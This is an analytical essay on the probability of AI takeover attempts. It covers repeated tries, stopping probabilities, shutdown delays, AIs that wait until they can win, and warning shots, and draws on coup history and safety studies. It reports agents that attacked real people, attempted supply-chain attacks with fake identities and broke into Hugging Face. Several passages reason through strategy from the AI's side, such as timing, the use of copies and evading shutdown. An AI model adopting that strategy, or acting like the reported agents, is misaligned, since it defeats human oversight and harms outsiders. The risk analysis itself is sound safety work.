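Learning between attempts can make the effective number of attempts larger than the actual number. Suppose an AI starts with a success rate of 0.1 per cent and learns enough from each failure to raise that rate by 0.1 percentage points. It has an even chance of at least one success after 37 attempts, instead of the 693 it would need without learning. Pizarro, for example, learned from a failed voyage that there was an empire to conquer. Defenders can also learn from failed attempts.

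Finally, more copies don't always mean more attempts. Cortés needed his 500 men together, and a hundred parties of five would not have had a hundred chances to take Tenochtitlan. Suppose a group could make one attempt with a 1 per cent chance, but divides its resources equally among ten. The result depends on how much each attempt loses:

- If a tenth of the resources gives a tenth of the chance, the group's overall chance stays at about 1 per cent.
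- If it gives a hundredth of the chance, the overall chance falls to 0.1 per cent.
- If it gives a third of the chance, the overall chance rises to about 3 per cent.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes the number of attempts an agent gets from the number of times it can interact with its environment during each attempt. Some tasks require information that the agent can only get by interacting, and extra short attempts can't make up for having too few interactions in each one.

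### What happens when models try thousands of times

Researchers have studied repeated attempts most closely on mathematics and programming problems, where the technique is called *repeated sampling*. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), an early study, let models that are now very old try each problem up to 10,000 times, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 per cent of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43 per cent with one attempt.

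This was a large gain, but much smaller than the formula for independent attempts predicts. If every fault had a 15.9 per cent chance of being fixed on each attempt, 27 attempts would have fixed 99 per cent of them. The table gives the effective number of attempts for three of the results, assuming we don't know how hard a particular problem is.

| Model and problems | Solved with one attempt | Attempts per problem | Solved at least once | Effective number of attempts |
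|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software faults | 15.9% | 250 | 56% | about 5 |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics | 0.27% | 10,000 | 57% | about 310 |
| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 10,000 | 7.1% | about 370 |

None of the eight Pythia models solved any of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each problem. Brown and colleagues suspected that these models had been trained on too little code. Repeated attempts can help only if the chance of success is above zero, and for these models it was either zero or too small to detect.

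*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the gains slow down. For any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula implies. Averaged over many problems, however, progress usually follows a *power law*, in which each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the remaining shortfall from full success by about the same factor. The easy problems are solved quickly, and further gains in the average then depend on the problems with tiny success rates.

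If every problem has a success rate of 0.5, seven attempts leave fewer than 1 per cent unsolved. If the success rates are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is still 0.5, but the share unsolved after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1). It then takes 99 attempts to reach 1 per cent and 199 to reach 0.5 per cent.

Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the pattern with 128 mathematics problems and with *jailbreaks*, attempts to get a model to answer a harmful request that it should refuse. They also proved that a power law appears only when enough problems have success rates close to zero. One model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, answered all 159 harmful requests within the permitted number of attempts. It had no group of requests with success rates that low, so the attackers' success rose faster than a power law.

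The same reasoning applies to a single threat with an unknown success rate. After 98 failures, Laplace's rule lowers the estimated chance that an AI will succeed on its next attempt from an initial 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Using the initial estimate to calculate the chance of success over another hundred attempts would ignore the evidence from those failures that the task is difficult.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

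A safety test of a few hundred runs will usually miss an event that happens once in 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks from small tests. They sent a model many different queries and estimated the probability that each would produce some harmful behaviour, even if it hadn't yet done so. They then took the ten highest probabilities, fitted a trend to them, and extended it to predict the worst cases among a much larger number of queries. If the queries have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

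1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, and 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also generated 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants and forecast how likely the worst of them would be to make a model choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of this probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method.

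A factor of ten can matter. Over 10,000 attempts, a success rate of 1 in 100,000 gives just under a 10 per cent chance of at least one success, but a rate of 1 in 10,000 gives 63 per cent. The tests of power-seeking were multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does when it can act freely. The forecasts also assume that later queries resemble the tested ones, which would not be true if attackers adapted. Still, the method gives developers some idea of *s* before the first success, when they cannot estimate it by counting successes.

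When a test produces successes, researchers often estimate the chance of at least one in *k* attempts, known as *pass@k*. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the usual estimator, which is the share of possible groups of *k* recorded attempts that include at least one success. GPT-5.5 at first completed 2 of 10 runs on AISI's range The Last Ones. Those ten runs form 252 possible groups of five, of which 56 contain no success, so the estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is 78 per cent.

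Ten runs are weak evidence about what would happen in 1,000, though. A model with a true success rate of 26 per cent would still fail all ten about 5 per cent of the time. The estimate also applies only to the model as it is now, and further training could make rare successes routine.

### Why coups are harder to repeat than code

Programming problems suit repeated attempts unusually well because wrong answers do no damage, every attempt starts from the same problem, and automatic tests identify the right answer. Brown and colleagues found that being able to identify the right answer was essential. On mathematics problems, the share for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 attempts to 98.4 per cent with 10,000. But when the researchers used majority voting or a second model's scores to choose an answer, the largest improvement over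 the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

An AI planning a takeover would have a similar problem. It might write 10,000 plans, one of which would work, and not know which. The only full test of a coup plan is to carry it out, and an attempt changes the country, partly because opponents remember it, as Lenin's opponents in 1917 remembered the revolution of 1905.

Many harmful acts fall between the two extremes. An AI can test an attack on its own copy of a company's software thousands of times without anyone noticing, then use the version that worked, but it can't privately test whether a particular general will join a conspiracy. Private repetition can therefore raise the success rate of some stages of a plan to nearly 100 per cent and leave others unchanged. If the AI could perfect eight stages of the first section's ten-stage plan in private, the plan's overall chance of success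 would rise from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4. This would help the AI more than open repetition, which would take 295 independent attempts at the original plan to reach the same 25 per cent.

### Ten runs out of 122

Most copies don't attempt anything harmful, so we can't treat the number of copies as the number of attempts. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) is rare in counting both the runs in which AI agents did something seriously out of bounds and the runs in which they didn't. AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge, for a total of 122 runs, with open internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, with 19 such actions in total.

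Ten of the 122 runs went wrong, a rate of 8.2 per cent. Some of these runs produced more than one of the 19 actions, so dividing 19 by 122 would give the average number of actions per run rather than the chance that a run goes wrong. The rate varied a great deal between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
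| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the runs had been independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall rate would be about 4.5 to 14 per cent, but it should be wider because the runs were connected. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, since some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

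In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack of this type in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

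Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra pursued attacks in 60 of 499 samples when the researchers didn't say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they told it not to. Even at the lower rate, 0.4 per cent, there would be about a 50 per cent chance of at least one such attack in 173 independent runs, and companies run their models far more often than that.

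Mythos 5 responded less to information about its targets. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that its attack rate didn't fall when AISI restarted it from a summary of its earlier actions and made clear that the target was a real person. A tendency this persistent is likely to affect many copies in the same situation, so their misbehaviour would be correlated.

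The 8.2 per cent figure does not estimate how often an AI attempts a catastrophe. The agents attacked outsiders in order to solve the challenge that AISI had set. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. AISI isn't sure when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world. An agent that deceives a programmer to finish a test has shown that it will misbehave for a small goal, which is worrying, but there is no sign that it wanted power or would have known how to get it.

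The 8.2 per cent figure is also not a success rate. The most serious attempts all failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although in several cases only an alert person had prevented it. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, an analyst would need the share of runs in which an AI tries to cause one and the share of those attempts that succeed. If one run in a million included a serious attempt, a hundred million runs would include about 100 attempts. If each attempt independently had a one in 200 chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be 39 per cent.

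That figure also assumes that every run goes ahead, whatever happens in earlier ones. AISI ended every run within an hour of its first security alert.

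## How does a detected failure change the odds?

AISI could end those runs because it was running the agents itself. The formula 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n* does not account for such a response.

### Three ways an attempt can end

Suppose instead that each attempt has three possible results. It succeeds with probability *s*. With probability *q*, the stopping probability, it fails, somebody notices, and the response prevents any further attempt. Otherwise, with probability 1 − *s* − *q*, it fails but the AI can try again.

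Call the chance of eventual success *P*. An AI that has failed without consequences is back where it began, so its chance is still *P*. This gives:

*P* = *s* + (1 − *s* − *q*)*P*

Moving the *P* terms to one side leaves (*s* + *q*)*P* = *s*, and therefore:

*P* = *s* / (*s* + *q*)

If each attempt has probability *s* of succeeding and *q* of bringing a shutdown, the series ends at the first success or shutdown. The chance that it ends in success is *s*/(*s* + *q*), so the odds of eventual success are *s* to *q*. Failures without consequences do not affect these odds because they only delay the result.

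If the AI can make at most *n* attempts, its chance of succeeding is *s*/(*s* + *q*) multiplied by 1 − (1 − *s* − *q*)^*n*. The table uses a success probability *s* of 0.01.

| Stopping probability (*q*) | Chance of success with up to 10 attempts | Up to 100 | Up to 1,000 | No limit | Average number of attempts with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | 100% | 100 |
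| 0.01 | 9.1% | 43% | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| 0.05 | 7.7% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2 |

When *q* is 0.5, the AI makes about two attempts on average, so being allowed a thousand helps it very little. Even a small stopping probability greatly lowers the chance of eventual success if *s* is smaller still. An AI with a 1 in 200 chance of success per attempt would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 unimpeded attempts, but if *q* were 0.05, its chance would never exceed about 9 per cent.

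Halving *q* doubles the odds of eventual success, just as doubling *s* does. A comparison with Lenin or Cortés is at best evidence about *s*, not *q*, because *q* depends on who is watching the AI and what they can do to it.

The two probabilities are linked because only a failed attempt can lead to a shutdown. If every failure ends the series, *q* is 1 − *s*, and the formula reduces to *P* = *s*, the chance of success in a single attempt. If half of all failures end it, the AI needs a success rate of one third to have an even chance overall. Repetition then helps a little, but a very unreliable plan will still probably fail.

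### Slow responses

The formula also assumes that the response takes effect before the next attempt. In practice somebody has to work out what an alert means, find a person with the authority to act, and carry out the decision. If the AI makes *d* more attempts in that time, its chance of success becomes:

*P* = 1 − [*q* / (*s* + *q*)] × (1 − *s*)^*d*

The term in brackets is the chance that a failure triggers a shutdown before any attempt has succeeded. The last term is the chance that all *d* late attempts also fail. With *s* at 0.01 and *q* at 0.5, the chance of success is 2 per cent with no delay, 11 per cent with a delay of ten attempts, 27 per cent with thirty and 64 per cent with a hundred.

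Better detection does little if the shutdown is slow. If every failure triggered a shutdown, but the AI could make thirty more attempts before it took effect, its chance of success would fall only from 27.5 to 26.8 per cent. Shortening the delay from thirty attempts to ten would reduce that chance by more than half.

A short delay between detecting a failed attempt and shutting the system down matters more when the system runs as many copies. Suppose an attempt takes ten hours and shutdown takes three. After a failure is detected, a single copy can't finish another attempt before shutdown, but a hundred copies with staggered starts finish about ten attempts an hour, so they can finish about thirty.

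A delay helps only an actor who is ready to use it. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Beer Hall Putsch (Munich Putsch)* describes how Hitler burst into a Munich beer hall on the evening of 8 November 1923 and forced three Bavarian leaders at gunpoint to support him. His ally Erich Ludendorff later let them leave, and they ordered police and soldiers to suppress the revolt. The plotters had a few hours before the authorities could organise, but they had failed to seize the city's communications, and Hitler hesitated for much of that time.

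### A hundred attempts at once

If the AI makes all its attempts at once, no failure can stop the others, and the original formula applies again. With *s* at 0.01, a hundred simultaneous, independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, against 2 per cent for attempts made one after another with *q* at 0.5.

However, exposure also becomes much more likely. If *q* is 0.05, a single attempt has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a way that would bring a shutdown. Among a hundred attempts, at least one such failure is more than 99 per cent likely. This doesn't matter to the AI if one success achieves its whole goal. But if the success is only an early stage of a longer plan, the failures may raise enough alarm to undo it. And if all the attempts fail, which happens 37 per cent of the time, the AI has probably lost its chance to try again.

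Somebody may also discover the plan before it begins. Suppose each copy independently has a 5 per cent chance of revealing it, and discovery stops every copy. One copy would then succeed just under 1 per cent of the time and 18 copies about 7 per cent, but a hundred copies would succeed only about 0.4 per cent of the time, because somebody would almost always discover the plan first.

Simultaneous attempts can't learn from one another either, and their timing has to match. Fidel Castro planned to land in Cuba on 30 November 1956 to join an uprising in the city of Santiago. According to The Conversation's *Fidel Castro and the revolution that (almost) wasn’t*, he had packed 82 men onto a yacht designed for about two dozen, and its worn gears made the crossing very slow. The uprising began while he was still at sea. He ran aground on 2 December, ten miles from the agreed meeting place, and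 the army crushed the uprising at about the same time. Software can keep to a timetable more reliably than an old yacht, but AI copies that can't communicate still have to reach the same judgment about when to act.

### Plotters who tried again

Castro had already failed once, on 26 July 1953, when he led about 136 rebels in an attack on the Moncada barracks in Santiago while another two dozen attacked a barracks in Bayamo. Soldiers captured and then executed most of the roughly 60 attackers who died. A court sentenced Castro to 15 years in prison, but an amnesty freed him and his companions after 22 months.

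The landing in 1956 went almost as badly. Government troops surprised the rebels three days after they came ashore, and only about 20 men escaped, in scattered groups. For several days Castro commanded just two of them. The Conversation notes that United Press and the New York Times reported his death as fact. He regrouped in the mountains, won support from the urban opposition and the labour movement, and entered Havana in triumph in January 1959.

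Hitler was also lucky in how the authorities responded to his failure. Judges convicted him of high treason in April 1924 and sentenced him to five years, but he was free by December. German History in Documents and Images' *The Defendants in the Hitler-Ludendorff Trial (April 1, 1924)* notes that five years was the legal minimum, that he was released early despite a previous conviction, and that the court chose not to seek his deportation although he was a foreign national. The authorities banned the Nazi Party after the putsch but lifted the ban in 1925, after he publicly promised to seek power by legal means.

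Neither man escaped detection. The whole of Munich knew about the putsch, and Castro stood trial. It is therefore useful to break the stopping probability into three parts:

*q* = (1 − *s*) × P(somebody detects the failure) × P(the response ends the series, given detection)

For an armed attack on a barracks, the second factor is close to 1. The third was lower than the prison sentences suggested, because it depended on decisions that judges, prison officials and politicians made months or years later.

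Hitler's case also shows that a response may block one method and leave others open. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, he concluded that he couldn't overthrow the republic by force without the army and police, and then tried to destroy it from within through elections. The putsch and the later campaign had different probabilities of success, so a model with a single *s* describes his career poorly.

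Talking Points Memo's *The Difference Between the Coup Plotters Who Are Held to Account* gives two other examples. Jerry Rawlings led a failed coup in Ghana in May 1979 and a successful one the next month, and Hugo Chávez went to prison for a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992 and won the presidency in 1998. According to the article, only a few failed coup leaders later take power. Calculating the rate would require a count of every failed coup leader, including those who died in the attempt, not just the famous ones.

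Failed coup plotters who get another chance may be no worse at plotting than those who succeeded. The Journal of Politics blog's *The Morning After* says that coup attempts often fail partly by chance, for reasons as ordinary as bad weather or a poor network connection. If bad weather ruined the first attempt, the same people could have about the same chance of success on a second.

A failed coup can affect people who took no part in it, since purges often follow. Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d’état*, propose that leaders who survive a coup attempt use the opportunity to remove known and potential rivals and deter others, and that leaders who purge more harshly tend to stay in office longer afterwards. If they are right, one plotter's failure lowers other plotters' chances. But the leader has to find these rivals one by one and may miss some.

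### One shutdown for every copy

A developer may be able to stop all copies of an AI at once, unlike human plotters who act independently. Suppose there are 100 such plotters, each with *s* at 0.01 and *q* at 0.5, and a stop means the arrest of one plotter. Each has about a 2 per cent chance of eventual success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86 per cent. If 100 copies of an AI with the same *s* and *q* take turns, and the developer withdraws them all after the first failure that leads to a response, their combined chance is only about 2 per cent.

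People kept attempting coups and conquests after others had failed, and somebody eventually succeeded. An equal number of equally able AI copies might all be stopped after one detected failure, before any of them succeeded. The historical record therefore needs adjusting before anyone applies it to AI copies.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares withdrawing a badly misbehaving model to a car manufacturer's recall of a faulty one. A recall works because the manufacturer can find the cars. A developer can switch off copies on its own servers but can't withdraw copies that other people have downloaded or stolen. If the developer in the example can reach only 90 of the 100 copies, and others have to track down the remaining ten one by one, the chance of at least one success rises from 2 per cent to about 20 per cent.

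The developer also has to conclude that one copy's behaviour reveals something about the others. *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a LessWrong post, argues that future AIs will mostly be copies or close relatives of one another, because training a model costs far more than running it and developers tend to imitate what has worked. One commenter replied that a model's alignment, meaning how well its goals match what people want, depends heavily on how developers adapt it to particular tasks, so a common origin wouldn't be enough to make systems similarly aligned. The commenter still expected that result, because people would work to make the systems safe. If a common origin settles a model's goals, one exposed copy is strong evidence against the rest. But if adaptation matters more, the fault may lie in one version, and its developer might reasonably leave the others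 running.

Similarity between models could also weaken the response to a detected failure. The post's author thought that organisations would often copy an existing approach even after somebody had shown that it had safety problems. The replacement for a withdrawn model might then have the same flaw and resume the attempts.

### Unnoticed failures and stronger defences

An attempt that nobody notices can't lead to a shutdown. If people noticed every failure and shut the AI down after the first, an AI with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt would have a 1 per cent chance overall. If they noticed only one failure in ten, but always shut the AI down when they did, its chance of eventually succeeding would be about 9 per cent. EleutherAI, a research group, makes a similar distinction in a model of uncooperative AI behaviour, where developers can work on fixing only the misbehaviour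 they have documented. It is unclear how many failures would go unnoticed, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it had gained control.

People can also notice a failure and misread it. A developer may mistake a deliberate act for an ordinary software fault, repair the fault and let the copies continue. Or it may wrongly believe it has withdrawn every copy, much as newspapers wrongly reported in December 1956 that Castro was dead. The series can also end without any attempt having been exposed, if the developer shuts a model down because of a false alarm or retires it for commercial reasons.

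Stronger defences can have the same effect as a shutdown. Suppose the AI can keep trying for ever, but the defenders learn enough from each failure to halve its chance of success next time. If the first attempt has a 1 per cent chance, the second has 0.5 per cent, the third 0.25 per cent and so on, and the chance that any attempt ever succeeds is about 2 per cent. That is the same as with a fixed 1 per cent success rate and a 50 per cent chance of being stopped after each failure. If each failure cuts the next attempt's chance by only a tenth, the overall chance of success is a little under 10 per cent. To reduce the odds this way, the defenders have to notice each failure, find out what the attacker did and correct the weakness everywhere it occurs.

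### What attackers learn from failing

The attacker may be learning at the same time. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traced repeated attempts in American medical research grant applications, start-up companies and terrorist attacks. Its terrorism data covered 170,350 attacks by 3,178 organisations between 1970 and 2017, and an attack counted as a success if it killed at least one person.

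In all three fields, the last failure before a success was better than the first, though the evidence for start-ups was weak. If luck alone decided the results, there would be no such improvement. Among terrorist groups, the later failed attacks wounded more people. But long runs of failure were more common than they would have been if luck alone had decided the results or if everyone had learned steadily.

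Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which every attempt has many components, such as the budget and the supporting data in a grant application. For each component, a person either makes a new version or reuses the best one from the last *k* attempts. Below a critical value of *k*, good versions get lost and quality soon stops improving. Above it, quality keeps rising and each new attempt takes less time to prepare. Two people who start with the same ability can therefore get very different results if one draws on slightly more past attempts.

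The data fitted this account fairly well. In all three fields, about as many people and groups never succeeded as eventually did, and those that never succeeded had failed about as many times. Their first attempts were no worse on average, but by the second failure, those who later succeeded were already improving and trying again sooner. Yin and colleagues treated a case as closed after five years without another attempt, which doesn't distinguish a terrorist group that gave up from one that the police had broken up.

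For an AI, *k* depends partly on whether its copies keep records that later copies can use. If every copy starts afresh, *k* is zero and the next copy learns nothing, even from a hundred failures. In AISI's tests, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left.

Learning matters more when the stopping probability, *q*, is low. Take an AI whose success rate starts at 1 per cent and rises by one percentage point after each failure. If *q* is 0.5, learning raises its eventual chance of success from 2 per cent to just under 4 per cent, because the series usually ends before the AI has learned much. If *q* is 0.05, learning raises the chance from 17 per cent to 57 per cent. An estimate that treats *s* as fixed is least reliable when failures seldom end the series.

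### An AI that waits

A cautious AI might not begin the series until its chances had improved. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes an AI that collects a reward in every period but risks being shut down by people. The AI can instead accept a one-off loss to seize control, and then collect the reward without that risk. For simplicity, the paper assumes that seizing control always works.

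An AI has a reason to hold back if its attempt could fail. Suppose that continuing under human control is worth half as much to it as winning, that a failed attempt is worth nothing, and that trying has no other downside. It would then do better to wait unless its chance of success were above one half. But an AI that expected its developer to replace it the next day, and wanted nothing its successor would provide, would have nothing to lose by trying, even with a 1 in 200 chance of success.

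An AI that waits also risks being replaced before it acts. If its chance of success doubles every month and a failure would rule out further attempts, waiting another month is worthwhile as long as the risk of replacement in that month is below 50 per cent. According to the LessWrong discussion, an AI might not mind replacement if it expected its successor to have similar goals, though one commenter asked why misaligned AIs would have similar goals.

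Another participant in that discussion distinguished three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging one's own chances. If an AI can deceive people and judge its chances before it can take over, it won't try until it is likely to succeed, even if all three abilities grow gradually. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, takes a similar view and says that any visible disaster will probably come from a much less capable AI than the one to worry about.

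A record of failures is hard to interpret if the AIs that made the attempts differ from those that waited. A hundred independent attempts with no success would normally suggest, with 95 per cent confidence, that the success rate was below about 3 per cent. But if those attempts came from AIs that had misjudged their chances or were about to be replaced, the limit would apply only to AIs like them, and not to a more capable AI that was still waiting to act.

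## Would failed attempts come first, and would people act on them?

An AI that waits until it can win gives no warning, but some AIs may misjudge when that is. The blogger titotal argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024) that if many AIs are plotting against people, the first to attack will probably be one that badly overestimates its chances. The title refers to a World of Warcraft player who, in a well-known video, charges at monsters while his team is still planning the attack and gets the whole team killed. An overconfident AI could similarly spoil the plans of more patient ones, because its failure would be a *warning shot*, a failed or limited harmful act by an AI that alerts people to a larger danger.

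### A thousand plotters

In titotal's simplest model, 1,000 AIs are secretly plotting to take over the world. Each would need ten years of preparation to have, say, an 80 per cent chance of winning. None of them knows how long it needs, so each estimates the time and attacks once that time has passed. The estimates follow a normal distribution with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of two.

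About two thirds of the estimates are within two years of the right answer, but the date of the first attack depends only on the lowest estimate. In the run that titotal illustrates, the first attack comes after about 3 years. Over many runs, it most often comes at about 3.8 years and never close to ten.

With ten AIs, the most common time rises to 7.5 years, and the first attacker is still almost never ready. With three, titotal finds a reasonable chance that the first attack comes on time. We can check this without a simulation, because each AI is as likely to guess too high as too low. The chance that none of them attacks early is therefore one half to the power of the number of AIs, which is one in eight for three AIs, about one in a thousand for ten, and practically zero for 1,000.

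A second version of the model releases the AIs one after another over five years. As the AIs become more capable, the preparation they need falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of their estimates falls from three years to one. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack was 7.6 years premature and came after 1.7 years, before most of the more accurate AIs had been released.

Some settings favour the plotting AIs. In one run, titotal spread the releases over 50 years, during which the required preparation fell from 100 years to one and the standard deviation of the AIs' errors fell from ten years to 0.1. The overconfident early AIs were still preparing when a capable and accurate one attacked. Lowering the initial requirement from 100 years to 70 made the first attack premature again. Patient AIs therefore do best when capability improves quickly and early errors are small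 compared with the time required.

The model predicts when the first attack comes, but not whether it fails. An AI that attacks after four years of a ten-year plan presumably has much less than an 80 per cent chance of succeeding. But if it still had a 10 per cent chance, one in ten premature attacks would be a catastrophe rather than a warning.

### Shared errors and patient AIs

The model also assumes that the AIs make independent errors, which is unlikely if they are copies or close relatives of one another. Suppose the estimates have the same mean and standard deviation as before, but a correlation of 0.9. The first of 1,000 attacks then comes after about eight years on average, and the chance that none of the AIs attacks early is about 14 per cent, the same as for fewer than three independent AIs. If every copy makes the same estimate, there is effectively one plotter, with an even chance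 of being ready.

Another objection is that a cautious AI would allow for its own uncertainty and wait until it was nearly certain to win. titotal accepts that some would but sees no reason to expect that all would. If all 1,000 AIs in the first model added 6.4 years to their estimates, the first attack would have an even chance of coming too soon. But if just ten of them made no adjustment, at least one of those ten would almost certainly attack too soon.

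Some AIs might also attack knowing that they would probably fail. An AI that put an enormous value on winning might accept a one in a million chance. Others might attack because they fear a rival, as titotal has argued in separate modelling. If AIs with different goals will eventually fight one another, an AI's chance of final victory is roughly its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of rivals. If its chance of defeating humanity doubles every year while the number of rivals triples, its chance of final victory falls by a third each year. It then does best to attack at once, however poor its chances, and weak AIs would have the most reason to hurry.

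The argument works only if there are many plotters and enough time for the incompetent ones to act first. titotal concedes that it fails if one AI goes from harmless to unstoppable before anyone can react, but considers this extremely unlikely. An alliance of careful AIs might also suppress the reckless ones. titotal replies that people might detect such an alliance, and that its members would have a lot to gain by betraying it.

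A first attack might be feeble enough to reassure people, since the AI that is worst at predicting whether it will succeed is probably also bad at fighting. titotal thinks this matters only if few AIs are plotting, because a series of increasingly strong attacks would be hard to ignore. That reply is weaker if the AIs' forecasting errors are correlated, since there may then be only one or two early failures before a much more capable attempt.

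### When there is no second chance

People who worry about AI often say that developers must align a dangerously capable AI correctly on the "first critical try", because a failure would leave nobody to try again. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that any action that could be fatal is a critical try in a trivial sense. Drinking from a bottle of water means betting your life that it isn't poisoned, but the risk is too small to cause alarm.

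People also get some difficult things right the first time. Engineers landed astronauts on the Moon at the first attempt, after learning from many tests in which failure would have done less harm. Carlsmith thinks the same kind of learning is possible with AI, since developers may catch an AI trying to seize power and study what went wrong. He therefore thinks the main difficulty is that the cases people can learn from may differ from one in which they would not survive a failure. For example, an AI might deliberately behave well whenever people could survive its misbehavior.

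Carlsmith considers the critical moment to be when AIs gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that they would succeed in disempowering humanity if they tried. From then on, people's safety depends on what the AIs choose to do. He distinguishes four kinds of such advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What would disempower humanity | Carlsmith's view of how avoidable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI acts without help from other AIs | Worth trying to avoid, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
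| Coordination | Several AIs agree to act together | Harder to avoid, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power within a short period, without any agreement | Harder still, because cutting off communication between them isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power over a long period, without any agreement | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have longer to correct each case |

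He usually counts copies of a model as one AI if they have the same origin and work towards the same result in the world. By that standard, a hundred million copies with one aim could have a unilateral advantage. He also notes that an advantage may develop gradually. Each AI in a series might be somewhat more likely to succeed than the last, so there may be no clear first critical try.

The distinction between the two correlated kinds depends on how quickly people respond. Suppose it takes people a month to contain an AI that escapes from its developer. If an AI escapes every six months, people can contain each one before the next escapes, and they are dealing with an escape only about one sixth of the time. If one escapes every week, they are dealing with more than four at once, and containment may slow down as staff become overloaded.

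Carlsmith gives several reasons why AIs that have never communicated might act at about the same time. A war or natural disaster could make everyone easier to attack. One AI's attempt could also prompt others to join in, either because the disorder improves their chances or because they expect stricter controls if the attempt fails. titotal mentions the same possibility. It weakens the case for welcoming a premature attack, because people would have no time to use the warning from one failure if dozens of AIs responded by attacking in the same week.

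### Who would listen?

titotal expects people to respond strongly. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and were followed by two decades of stricter airport security, and the Chernobyl accident set back nuclear power for much longer than its death toll might suggest. An AI that deliberately killed people would, on this view, create overwhelming pressure for drastic safety measures. So might a well-meaning AI that killed people by mistake, since the public may not care about the difference.

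The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is much less hopeful. Its page *Can we just pull the plug?* says that companies have already seen AIs plan to steal their own *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and have found reasons to dismiss each incident. The companies said that the AI was too incompetent to succeed, or that only an artificial test could have produced the behaviour. Switching off a model also means losing revenue. Because the website expects no warning from the most dangerous AIs, it advises people to act on the warnings they already have.

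The dismissals may sometimes be correct, because a failed attempt by an incompetent AI in a contrived test is weak evidence that a competent one would succeed elsewhere. They become a problem if no possible incident would count as evidence. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post that supports an immediate halt to work on more capable general AI, observes that many people are waiting for more evidence, partly because the harms from current AI are much smaller than those predicted for future systems.

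Even a full response could come too late. The AI researcher David Krueger has described an exercise in Washington, D.C., with well-known AI thinkers and current and former officials. In the scenario, an AI went rogue, giving the players a very clear warning. They shut AI down worldwide and unplugged the servers, but this took several months, and by then a highly capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would eventually outmanoeuvre everyone else. Krueger adds that by switching everything off, they had also lost the AIs that might have helped to fight it.

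An exercise like this can't show that a real shutdown would fail, because the players and organisers decided how capable the AI was and what it could do from a handful of computers. It does illustrate how easy it is to overlook delay when estimating the stopping probability. The players detected the AI and agreed to stop it, which was the strongest possible response, but the attempt continued because of the delay.

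### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well the agents could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products so that the results would show what the models could do. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

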